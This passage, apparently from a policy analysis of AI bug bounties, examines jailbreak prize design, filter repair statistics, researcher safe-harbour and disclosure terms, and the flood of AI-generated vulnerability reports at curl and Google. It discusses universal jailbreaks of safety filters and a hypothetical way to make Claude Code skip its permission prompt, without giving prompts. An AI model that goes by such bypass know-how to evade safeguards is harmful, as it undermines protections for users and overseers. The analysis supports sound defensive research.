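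In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the main reward and turned these campaigns into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6. The announcement doesn't say whether the reward is limited to the first finder, so a second finder should ask whether she would also receive $50,000.

None of these four announcements gives results. The first three came out before testing had finished, but the July 2026 announcement also omits how many people took part in the earlier campaigns, how long they searched and whether anyone won. Outsiders cannot tell whether the $25,000 prizes went unclaimed or OpenAI paid them and fixed serious weaknesses.

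A first-finder prize limits the developer's costs, but it makes entrants less likely to be paid for a success. If ten researchers each have an independent 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, two will succeed on average, but at most one can win. Each researcher has about a 9% chance of winning, so a $25,000 prize pays her roughly $2,230 on average, compared with $5,000 if the developer paid everyone who succeeded. Some duplicated effort is useful because it shows that several people can find the same weakness, but the later finders who provide that evidence are not paid.

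These prizes can also delay reports. Suppose a researcher can answer seven of ten questions and expects a $2,000 partial award if she reports now. She thinks she has a 20% chance of answering the other three and winning $25,000, a chance worth $5,000 on average. If the developer might fix the weakness as soon as she reports it, she has a good reason to keep quiet while she works on the rest.

Anthropic avoided this problem by not changing the filters during the public challenge, so no report could spoil another participant's progress. That was safe because the challenge ran on a demonstration system. A developer testing a live product could patch the product but let the researcher continue on an unpatched copy.

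Once somebody wins a prize for finishing first, the other entrants have little reason to continue. Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first entrant to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. When two more entrants finished, it paid them another $25,000 in total, although they had not qualified for either prize. This was fair to them, but an unannounced payment can't motivate people to keep trying.

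The current Anthropic programme offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Paying for each one is better for finding several weaknesses, if the developer can afford it. Four different jailbreaks could cost $140,000, and staff must decide whether each is new. A developer with a small budget could offer a large prize for the first jailbreak and a smaller fixed sum for each later one that works differently.

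### Repairing and retesting

A developer can sometimes repair a filter by training it on the jailbreak it missed. Anthropic used language models to write variations on reported jailbreaks, then trained a new filter on those variations. In a test with about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 campaign, it trained on the earlier half and measured the attacks' success rate on the later half. The rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

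Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although putting it into production could take days. After the repair, the filter blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. A developer should therefore retest ordinary requests along with the original attack, or a series of repairs could gradually make the model useless to biologists.

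Some weaknesses require a redesign, which Anthropic expected to take weeks or months. After further testing exposed attacks that separate input and output filters missed, Cunningham and colleagues replaced those filters with one that judges each answer alongside the question that produced it. They then made the system cheaper to run and tested each version with more bounty participants. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

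| Filters | Model guarded | Queries | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest filters took an average of 27 hours to find, by participants' own estimates, while the one against the redesigned filter took 100. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the production version was the most robust, with one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. The trend is encouraging, but a single jailbreak is too little evidence to establish the ranking. If the production version were as easy to break as the two-stage filter, there would be about a 48% chance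 of seeing at most one serious jailbreak. Even at the oldest filters' rate, the chance would be 12%. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between campaigns.

People outside the bounty can also retest a repair. According to Anthropic, the government bodies CAISI and UK AISI examined several versions of its filters before it deployed them. Testers who have seen earlier versions can look for weaknesses that a repair left behind, while newcomers may spend much of their time learning how the system works.

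### When nobody wins

The public challenge shows how much a result can depend on the closing date. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Some people may also have started late, because Anthropic didn't announce the cash prizes until the third day.

A search that finds no universal jailbreaks still puts a rough upper limit on how often they turn up. If they turned up at random and at a steady rate, the 4,720 hours of the 2024 campaign would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 1,600 hours. The production version's test lasted an estimated 1,736 hours, which would rule out a rate above about one per 580 hours.

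Those limits rest on the unrealistic assumption that every hour is equally productive. The 183 active participants in 2024 spent an average of 26 hours each, but every finisher in the public challenge needed at least 33. The comparison is inexact because the two systems were different, but many people in the first campaign may have stopped before they had a serious chance of success. A total of 1,000 hours is weaker evidence when it comes from 50 people who each give up after 20 hours than when it comes from ten who each continue for 100.

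A bounty can miss jailbreaks, as the one for the two-stage filter did. Participants submitted 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty found some using automated tools and a great deal of effort, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. The bounty was still useful because it suggested that the filter would stop most people with ordinary tools and limited time, though it could not show that a well-equipped group would fail.

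Grading errors make a campaign with no winner harder to interpret. A lenient grader exaggerates the danger by passing long or evasive answers, as happened in 2024. A grader that wrongly fails good answers is worse, because it can hide a working jailbreak. In the public challenge, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. These errors probably made little difference, since participants could resubmit and Anthropic regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short.

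The same fault would matter more with a long list of questions and few retries. If a perfect jailbreak has a 90% chance of passing each of eight questions, it will pass all eight on the first attempt only 43% of the time. One retry on each failed question would raise this to 92%. A developer can measure the problem before launch by grading fresh answers from the unguarded model, which should pass every time.

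## Writing the terms for researchers: legal protection, secrecy and publication

People in an invited campaign have the developer's permission to attack its model, but someone who tries a jailbreak on the public version of ChatGPT or Claude usually doesn't, and is probably breaking the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found terms prohibiting this at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, among others. A company could close the account of a researcher who breaks these terms, or even sue her.

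A bounty's terms lift some of these prohibitions. They also restrict what a researcher may do with other people's data, when she may publish, and what she can do if the developer refuses to pay.

### Permission to test

OpenAI's November 2025 security bounty rules explicitly permit testing: "You are authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy." The rules take precedence over any conflicting agreement, so a ban in the ordinary terms of service shouldn't cancel the permission. If a developer omits this precedence clause, researchers are left with two contradictory documents.

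The permission covers only in-scope systems and, unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, only researchers' own accounts. Under the May 2026 terms of Anthropic's public bounty, a researcher may also exploit a flaw only as far as is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. To demonstrate the email agent's faulty web address, she could open two accounts of her own and show that one can read the other's inbox summaries, but she could not then count how many customers were exposed, even if a large number might raise her reward.

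### Safe harbour

American law gives developers two main grounds for suing a researcher. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers accessing a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues consider the danger real, noting that OpenAI tried to get the New York Times's lawsuit against it dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

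Safe harbour is meant to remove the threat of legal action. Anthropic promises not to "pursue any legal action because of your research or responsible disclosure", provided the researcher makes a good-faith effort to comply. But Anthropic decides whether she did, "in our sole determination". It says it will generally presume good faith if she follows its guidelines, which helps, but she has no one else to turn to if Anthropic decides she acted in bad faith.

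Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important change to make. In 2024 they criticised Anthropic and Meta for reserving "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith, and Anthropic was still using those words in May 2026. They also drafted model clauses for developers to copy. HackerOne later published its own wording, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which its customers can adopt. The table compares the three texts.

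| Promise to the researcher | Anthropic's public bounty | HackerOne's AI statement | Longpre and colleagues' model clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuit over good-faith research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The research counts as authorised | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Usage rules don't apply to the research | Not stated | Yes, on a limited basis | Yes, for that research only |
| Help if someone else sues | Not stated | Yes, if she asks | Yes |
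| A wrongly suspended account is restored | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Covers work on jailbreaks | Out of scope | Yes, as a potential flaw | Yes |

Anthropic might do some of these things anyway, but researchers can't rely on that. Its position on jailbreaks is particularly unclear. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (February 2025) excludes adversarial testing of models, and the safe harbour protects research done "in accordance with this Policy". The policy also welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but a researcher who sends one may not be protected for the work that produced it.

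OpenAI's approach is better because it promises safe harbour for research on "model issues" that follows its rules, even though it pays nothing for most jailbreaks. Protecting researchers costs a developer much less than rewarding them, so there is little reason to limit protection to research that qualifies for a reward.

Only about a fifth of the 264 vendors surveyed by Piao and colleagues offered a safe harbour. One appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI (about 32 of 48) and 18% of the others (about 22 of 120). Policies that mentioned AI were more complete in almost every respect, so the difference doesn't show that concern about AI led companies to protect researchers. The figures also don't separate clauses limited to conventional hacking from those that cover jailbreaks.

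### What a developer cannot promise

A developer can give up its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The department defined such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". Getting a chatbot to explain how to make a poison might not fit that definition, since it doesn't involve breaking into a system.

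Some tests are illegal even if the developer permits them. Longpre and colleagues warned that knowingly using a model to generate certain content, particularly images or video, can be a crime in some places, even for research. They recommended that governments create safe harbours for such testing, by statute if necessary.

Other companies also keep their right to take legal action against a researcher. HackerOne states that third parties "are not bound by this safe harbor statement", and Anthropic excludes systems that a contractor runs under an Anthropic web address. These limits are a bigger problem for testing agents than chatbots, because an agent may log in to a shop or send mail through someone else's server. A researcher can reduce the risk by testing against a website and mailboxes that she controls.

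An American company also cannot bind a foreign court. A researcher in another country is still subject to that country's laws on computer access and privacy, and a judge there may or may not give weight to the developer's permission. Explicit authorisation probably helps more than a bare promise not to sue, because many computer offences depend on whether the access was authorised. That is reason enough for a developer to include both.

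Few policies help researchers work out which laws matter. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the policies that didn't mention AI had a section on legal compliance, and three-quarters of those named no specific law. Anthropic similarly asks researchers to comply with "all applicable federal, state, and local laws", so a researcher who may be working alone for a $500 reward has to do the legal research.

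### Protecting accounts as well

A promise not to sue does not protect a researcher from losing the account she needs for her work. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. Each time, he lost the fee he had paid, and he could not easily open a new account because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

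Longpre and colleagues reported that the fear of losing access might also lead some researchers to choose mild attacks over dangerous ones. Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also left out anyone the rules had deterred completely.

They therefore proposed a "technical safe harbour" alongside the legal one. Under one version, universities and non-profits would decide who may test a model and give those researchers access keys that the developer can trace to the institution. Each institution would be responsible for misuse by its own researchers. The University of Michigan already played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. A developer unwilling to share this power could instead offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended unfairly.

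Delegated access would probably suit academics better than the self-taught hackers who do well in jailbreaking contests, because many of those hackers have no university to vouch for them. Longpre and colleagues also recognised that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out their critics. Anyone can appeal, but only after losing access.

The main objection to legal protection is that criminals will also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection would depend on what a person did, judged afterwards, so a malicious user would gain nothing from the claim. Judging afterwards works well for lawsuits, which follow an investigation, but less well for account suspensions, because a developer that sees someone extracting instructions for a nerve agent has to decide within minutes whether to cut them off. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to suspend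 the account first, review the case quickly, and give the user a named person to contact.

Researchers can make that review easier by identifying themselves in advance. Anthropic requires them to use a HackerOne email address and to add their HackerOne username to the requests they send. These identifiers are meant to help confirm reports, but staff could also use them to recognize that a suspicious account belongs to a registered bounty hunter.

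### What has changed since 2024

After reading an early draft of the proposal, and before it was published, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the boundaries remained ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

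A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), went beyond legal protection. Piao and colleagues summarise the later proposals as standardised reporting, legal protections and "supply-chain relays", which would pass a report to other companies that depend on the flawed model. The FLARE-AI form now provides standardised reporting.

HackerOne's AI statement adopts much of the proposed legal safe harbour, but it applies only to companies that choose to adopt it, which can then display a banner on their HackerOne page. CyberScoop named no company that had adopted it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered its questions. Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports in May 2026. HackerOne's record of that programme lists the platform's older safe harbour for security research as enabled. The field for the AI version is blank, which may mean only that nobody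 filled it in.

Developers have been slower to protect researchers' accounts from suspension than to promise not to sue. A lawsuit against a well-meaning researcher would embarrass a company, so it gives up little by promising not to bring one, whereas reviewing suspensions takes staff time every week.

### Other people's data

A researcher who comes across someone else's data must stop testing. OpenAI also requires her to report at once and "delete all copies of the information". Anthropic forbids her to download or keep any data she collects and requires her to mention accidental access in her report.

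Rules that require researchers to delete leaked data protect customers, but they also destroy the best evidence that a leak was serious. If the developer later rates the flaw as minor, the researcher can't use the deleted data to dispute the rating. She can still record the time, the account she used, the steps she took and the kind of data she saw, without keeping the contents. A developer should confirm in writing what its own logs contain before asking her to delete anything.

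If a researcher suspects that the model invented a medical record, it is safer to treat the record as real and let the developer check whether the patient exists, because looking the person up would be a further use of the data.

### Ownership, eligibility and tax

A researcher who submits to Anthropic's public bounty grants the company "full rights to use the vulnerability report data" to address vulnerabilities, including by sharing it with third parties. This clause is fairly modest, because Anthropic needs those rights to repair anything and the wording doesn't take away researchers' right to use their own work.

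Anthropic claims much broader rights in its invited jailbreak programme, the Model Safety Bug Bounty Program. The terms let it "indefinitely" use, store, share or publish everything a participant submits, including data from unsuccessful attempts, for safety research, model development and related purposes. Someone who spends 50 hours and finds nothing may therefore have supplied several hundred useful test prompts for free. A developer could offer a small payment for such logs, since it benefits from them whether or not the attempts succeed.

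Sanctions exclude some researchers. Google said in its 2025 *Bonus Awards Rules* that it could not accept reports from people in sanctioned territories, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, or pay them. It had also stopped paying people in Russia because of "administrative difficulties". Anthropic excludes anyone on a sanctions list or living in "any country that has been sanctioned by the United States Government". Read literally, this may exclude more people than a ban on embargoed countries would, because the United States has imposed narrower sanctions on many other countries. A list of places, like Google's, is easier to follow.

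Researchers are usually responsible for the tax on their rewards. Google, for example, makes them responsible for "any tax implications" where they live. A researcher who pays 30% keeps $35,000 of a $50,000 reward, and she should use the lower figure when deciding how long to search.

### Secrecy and the date of publication

Nearly all bounties ask researchers to keep a flaw secret while the developer repairs it. They differ much more in what happens afterwards.

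| Programme | When the researcher may publish | Time limit on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google's bounties | After reasonable notice and time for a repair | What is reasonable |
| OpenAI's security bounty | When OpenAI authorises it | 90 days, as an aim |
| Anthropic's public bounty | After written confirmation from Anthropic | None stated |
| Anthropic's invited jailbreak programme | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a repair | None stated |
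| OpenAI's GPT-5 biology bounty | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings | None stated |

Google describes its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers must give Google time to fix an issue to qualify for a reward, but Google says it does not try to control which issues they disclose or how. It also comments on drafts researchers choose to send. Of the approaches in the table, this one gives researchers the most freedom.

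OpenAI's 90 days are a target, so a researcher gains no automatic right to publish on day 91. In a separate policy on CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix. It promises to agree a timetable with them once the fix is in place. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers, and it excludes jailbreaks. The researcher's own article may therefore be the only public record of many flaws in ChatGPT.

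The invited programmes are far stricter. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they took part, but forbids them from revealing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in its current biology programme also sign one.

There is a good case for keeping the jailbreak methods themselves secret. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone plan a mass killing, and fixes to filters are seldom complete. Anthropic's retrained filter still let through 0.53% of attacks, and at that rate someone making 200 independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Publishing a "resolved" jailbreak could therefore give attackers a good place to start, whereas publishing an ordinary website flaw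 after it has been fixed is usually harmless.

Secrecy about the existence of a flaw is harder to defend. If a developer takes a year to repair a jailbreak, or decides not to, customers and regulators may never find out. The researcher can't tell them, and the published terms don't penalise the developer for delay. Longpre and colleagues also found that nervous researchers share results only with close contacts, which makes their work harder for others to check.

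Secrecy may do the most harm to other developers. A jailbreak that works on one company's model is often worth testing on others, and a flaw in a shared model affects every product built on it. In its public bounty, Anthropic says researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations and that it will "never attempt to restrict such disclosures". A researcher can therefore test another company's product and report what she finds, but she must not tell that company about the flaw in Anthropic's model without permission.

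The published guidelines contain no such exception for participants in the invited programme. They must get express consent before disclosing a jailbreak outside the programme, even if the same prompt gets past a rival's filters. Anthropic is allowed to share their data, so it could warn the rival, but it has not promised to. This is a poor arrangement for jailbreaks that might help someone build a weapon, because an attacker needs only one model that hasn't been fixed.

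Developers could fix most of this without releasing any dangerous prompts. They could let participants report confidentially to any other developer whose model has the same weakness. They could also let participants publish, after 90 days, the date of their report, the broad type of harm and whether a fix was in place. Some methods would need a longer delay, and an outside reviewer could decide which.

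Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI respects other companies' reporting processes when it finds flaws in their products, "subject to exceptions in this policy". Its own security bounty gives researchers no comparable exceptions.

### Discretion over payment

All of these developers keep control over what they pay. OpenAI's rewards are subject to its "published rules and discretion", a Google panel chooses the final amount of a bonus, and Anthropic judges jailbreaks by its "sole criteria and discretion". Some discretion is unavoidable, because developers can't list every harm an agent might do.

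A researcher must hand over her whole finding before she knows what it will earn. Anthropic forbids her to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, and OpenAI requires people who send it incident reports to do so "unconditionally". Such rules are necessary to prevent extortion, but they leave her with no bargaining power once she has submitted her finding, and her main protection is the developer's reputation.

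Researchers would have to take less on trust if they could read specific rules before starting work, as they can with Anthropic's. Anthropic says it pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, rewards only the first reproducible report of a flaw, and may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a documentation change. It also promises to judge each report under the policy in force when the report arrived.

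Neither OpenAI's security bounty nor Anthropic's public bounty sets out a way to appeal. OpenAI does promise a "detailed explanation" if it downgrades a report, so the researcher at least knows what to dispute. Earlier studies reviewed by Piao and colleagues consistently found that slow replies, arguments over severity and a lack of feedback frustrated bug hunters.

Appeals need not be expensive. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports a year, pays for 100 and hears appeals on a tenth of the other 900. At two hours each, the 90 appeals would take 180 hours of staff time, or $27,000 at $150 an hour. Limiting appeals to flaws that staff could reproduce would cost much less and still cover the most serious disputes. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear each appeal.

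### When the developer won't pay and the researcher wants to publish

This hypothetical case uses the actual terms of Anthropic's public bounty in May 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before running certain commands. A researcher finds a way to make it run one of them without asking, and reports the flaw on 1 June.

Anthropic had warned that it was working on a general fix for flaws of this kind, and that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. It closes her report on 10 June and pays nothing. She thinks the flaw she found has a different cause and will survive the fix, and she wants to write about it.

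She should raise the two matters in separate messages. In one, she can explain why the cause is different, offer to test the repair, and ask for a second person to review the decision. She could also ask HackerOne whether it will mediate. In the other, she can send a draft article, propose a date such as 1 September, and ask for written confirmation.

A researcher in a dispute over a few thousand dollars must not write "pay me or I'll publish on Friday", because the threat could create a legal problem for her. Anthropic bans threats to disclose a vulnerability irresponsibly, and anyone who makes them loses its safe harbour. HackerOne gives withholding findings until payment as an example of conduct that may not count as good faith.

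If Anthropic confirms the date, she can publish, leaving out anything that would help attackers if the repair isn't finished. But it might instead reply that the work is taking longer than expected, and then say the same in September. Its terms contain no deadline, so she would have to either wait or publish without confirmation. Publishing would probably put her outside the safe harbour, even though Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose and asks "only" to coordinate the timing.

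If Anthropic had said that there was no vulnerability, it couldn't easily object to an article about what she reported, because the secrecy rule covers "a discovered vulnerability". Even then, she should ask for that decision in writing.

Under OpenAI's security rules, she could point to the 90-day target, which would expire on 30 August, but she would still need authorisation to publish. Google would be in the weakest position to keep her quiet, because its main sanction for publishing too early is to withhold the reward, and she has already been refused one. She would still owe users reasonable time for a repair.

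A researcher who finds a flaw in an invited programme will have signed a non-disclosure agreement and could be sued for breaking it. She should therefore settle the terms of publication before she joins, while she can still decline.

The fairest rule for a public bounty would let the researcher publish after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, if the developer declines to pay. If the developer needs longer because publication would endanger people, it should have to give a reason and a new date. It could also pay the researcher for the extra wait.

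## Keeping reports useful when submissions multiply

Appeals and detailed explanations take staff time, and a developer has less of it for each researcher as reports multiply. In 2026 several bounty programmes for ordinary software stopped paying for reports or stopped accepting them, and most cited AI. A language model can write a convincing report of a vulnerability that doesn't exist, and checking it wastes time. The best models also find real vulnerabilities that people had missed for years, which the developer then has to repair.

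### When a bad report is worth sending

Suppose a developer pays a reward B for each valid report. Preparing a report takes money or time worth c to the submitter, and the developer accepts it with probability p. The submitter gains on average if pB exceeds c, which means p must be above c/B.

If a bounty pays $5,000, a report that takes $2,000 of work is worth sending only if it has more than a 40% chance of acceptance. If a model can produce the report for $5, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and a submitter can profit from reports that are almost certainly wrong.

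A submitter can also send low-quality reports in bulk. If each report costs $5 to produce and has a 0.5% chance of acceptance, a thousand would cost him $5,000 and earn him $25,000 on average. If the developer spends $100 checking each one, it pays $100,000 for triage and gets about five valid reports. The submitter has no reason to care about that cost because he pays none of it.

Larger rewards encourage people to send more weak reports. OpenAI's new base reward for a critical vulnerability in a core product is $30,000, so a report that costs $5 to produce breaks even if it has a 1 in 6,000 chance of earning that reward. OpenAI's quality multiplier does little to prevent this, since it increases the reward for good reports but doesn't penalize bad ones.

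A deposit would make the submitter bear some of the cost. Suppose he pays a deposit D, refunded only if the report is valid. He gains B with probability p and loses D with probability 1 − p, so submitting is profitable if pB − (1 − p)D exceeds c, which means p must be above (c + D)/(B + D).

A $50 deposit raises the threshold for the $5 report from 0.1% to about 1.1%. It barely affects the researcher who did $2,000 of work, whose threshold rises from 40% to 40.6%. But someone whose $5 reports each have a 3% chance of success would still make an average profit of $96.50 per report. The deposit would have to be about $258 to make reports with less than a 5% chance unprofitable, and about $876 for a 15% chance, which many honest researchers couldn't afford to risk.

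A developer that checks 1,000 reports at $100 each spends $100,000. That is $667 per valid report if 15% are valid, and $2,000 if only 5% are. If the number of reports doubles and the valid rate stays at 15%, each valid report still costs $667 to find, but the developer needs twice as many people for triage and has 300 flaws to repair instead of 150. Filtering out false reports helps a lot when the valid rate has fallen, but much less when there are more real flaws to repair.

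### What happened at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its code runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. It isn't an AI product, but its maintainers publish unusually detailed accounts of the reports they receive. From April 2019 they ran a bounty through HackerOne. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 for each vulnerability.

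Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. The share of valid submissions had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. He blamed "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated reports, and people who exaggerated whatever they found and rarely helped fix it. The team once received seven AI-generated reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026).

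| Period | Rewards | Number of reports | Valid rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Lower | Not given |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | About 15–16% |
| May 2026 | No | More than one a day, 4–5 times the 2024 rate | Not given |

The worthless reports mostly disappeared after curl stopped paying, but curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so the drop doesn't prove that money had attracted them. Some slop still reached the new inbox, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. Later that month, in *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg suggested that the move might explain part of the drop. When curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, the slop did not come back,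 so the platform was probably not the main reason for the drop.

The AI tools were also improving that spring, which could explain much of the change. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also offered bounties, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation but could not say why curl suffered more than the others.

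From March, curl received far more reports, and they were mostly accurate. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now involved AI and that most were of very high quality. He guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November the team had confirmed 81, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

This was better for curl's users but exhausting for its maintainers. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by late May he was spending almost all his days on security reports and working more than ever, although his normal week was already 50 hours. For each report he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the flaw had entered the code and draft a public advisory.

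Curl has received many valid reports without paying for them, but few AI developers could count on the same result. Curl is so widely used that finding a flaw in it is good publicity for a company with an AI security tool. One such company, Aisle, accounts for 35 published curl vulnerabilities. Finding a flaw in a little-known product brings much less publicity, so its developer would probably lose more by ending rewards.

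### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

A report can describe the program's behaviour correctly and still be wrong to call it a vulnerability. In early November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code with AI, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
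|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong finding recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The valid rate is 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if every finding that identified a real problem counts. Both rates are accurate, so whether the scan looks like spam or useful work depends on which one is used.

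Ordinary bugs made up a smaller share of curl's other reports, about 43% earlier in the year. The maintainers had also begun to demand more before classifying a bug as a low-severity vulnerability, which partly explains the scanner's low rate. Stenberg complains that many AI findings depend on combinations of settings that no real application would use. Fixing them protects hardly anyone but still takes maintainers' time. He thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

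Reviews with more human involvement have produced similar ratios. An engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in June, presumably using OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. The team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same AI scanner to find and report a memory error in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. An attack would have been very difficult, but the curl project rated the flaw as high severity, its first since October 2023, and brought its next release forward. A rule against AI-generated reports would have excluded this report along with the trivial ones.

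### Google, Intel and the Internet Bug Bounty

Google tried stricter standards before it stopped accepting reports. Its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program pays for flaws in the company's open-source projects. In March 2026, Google warned of a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing invented bugs or bugs with little impact, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Google began requiring stronger evidence for certain reward tiers. Researchers could provide a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source code with unusual inputs, or a fix the project had already merged.

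The Google statement that CSO Online (2026) quoted set a standard of proof and did not ban AI, although CSO Online described it as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions. A ban on such submissions would be hard to enforce and would turn away good work. OpenAI paid $6,500 to researchers at Hacktron for a series of linked flaws they found with one of Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*.

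On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme, though reports sent before then were unaffected. It blamed a rise in automated submissions and said that the "vast majority" were not valid. Google said it might still accept some product vulnerability reports through its Cloud programme, and it promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

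The pause suggests that the March requirement wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that asking for proof fails, because the requirement covered only some tiers. Google's statement also gave no figures. Even at curl's healthy rate of 15%, 85% of reports are not valid vulnerabilities, which someone could reasonably call the vast majority. Google's rate may have been much lower, or it may have had a similar rate but far more reports.

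Google has kept its other bounties open and expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. When it revised its Android and Chrome rewards, it lowered some of them and asked for short reports containing only a reproducer (a file or program that triggers the bug) and whatever else staff need to confirm the bug.

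Intel's case is weaker evidence about AI. In September 2026 it suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 and opened a disclosure programme with no rewards. Intel gave no reason. Phoronix guessed in *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* that AI-generated reports might have played a part. In January Intel had said it was considering "enhanced bounty and bonus criteria", so it may have been planning changes for other reasons.

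Intel could lose many vulnerability reports if it stopped paying for them. In 2020, 105 of the 231 vulnerabilities it addressed (45%) came through its bug bounty. Some of the researchers who reported them would presumably do so without a reward, but Intel can't count on all of them.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions on 27 March. HackerOne, which runs it, said AI-assisted research was increasing the coverage and speed of discovery. Security Affairs attributed the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports, but HackerOne's statement is at least as consistent with researchers finding more real flaws. A fund with a fixed budget can run short of money even if every report is valid.

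### Remedies and the people they exclude

| Remedy | Main cost to the developer | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Working proof | Isolated machines on which to run strangers' code | People who can recognise a flaw but can't build an attack |
| Deposit | Payments, refunds and disputes | People with little money, or no card the developer accepts |
| Reputation threshold | Flaws that newcomers would have reported | First-time reporters, including experts from other fields |
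| Submission limit | Slower news of some real flaws | Teams that find many flaws at once |
| Automated triage | Building the filter and checking its mistakes | People whose valid reports look unusual |
| Pay for repairs | Reviewing the proposed fixes | Anyone who can't see or change the code |
| No pay | Less deliberate searching | People who need the income |

Asking for a reproducer, or working proof of the bug, used to discourage false reports because building the proof took skill and time. Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". The requirement therefore discourages bad reports less, but it still makes them quicker to check because staff can run the reproducer before reading anything. This saves considerable time when AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines.

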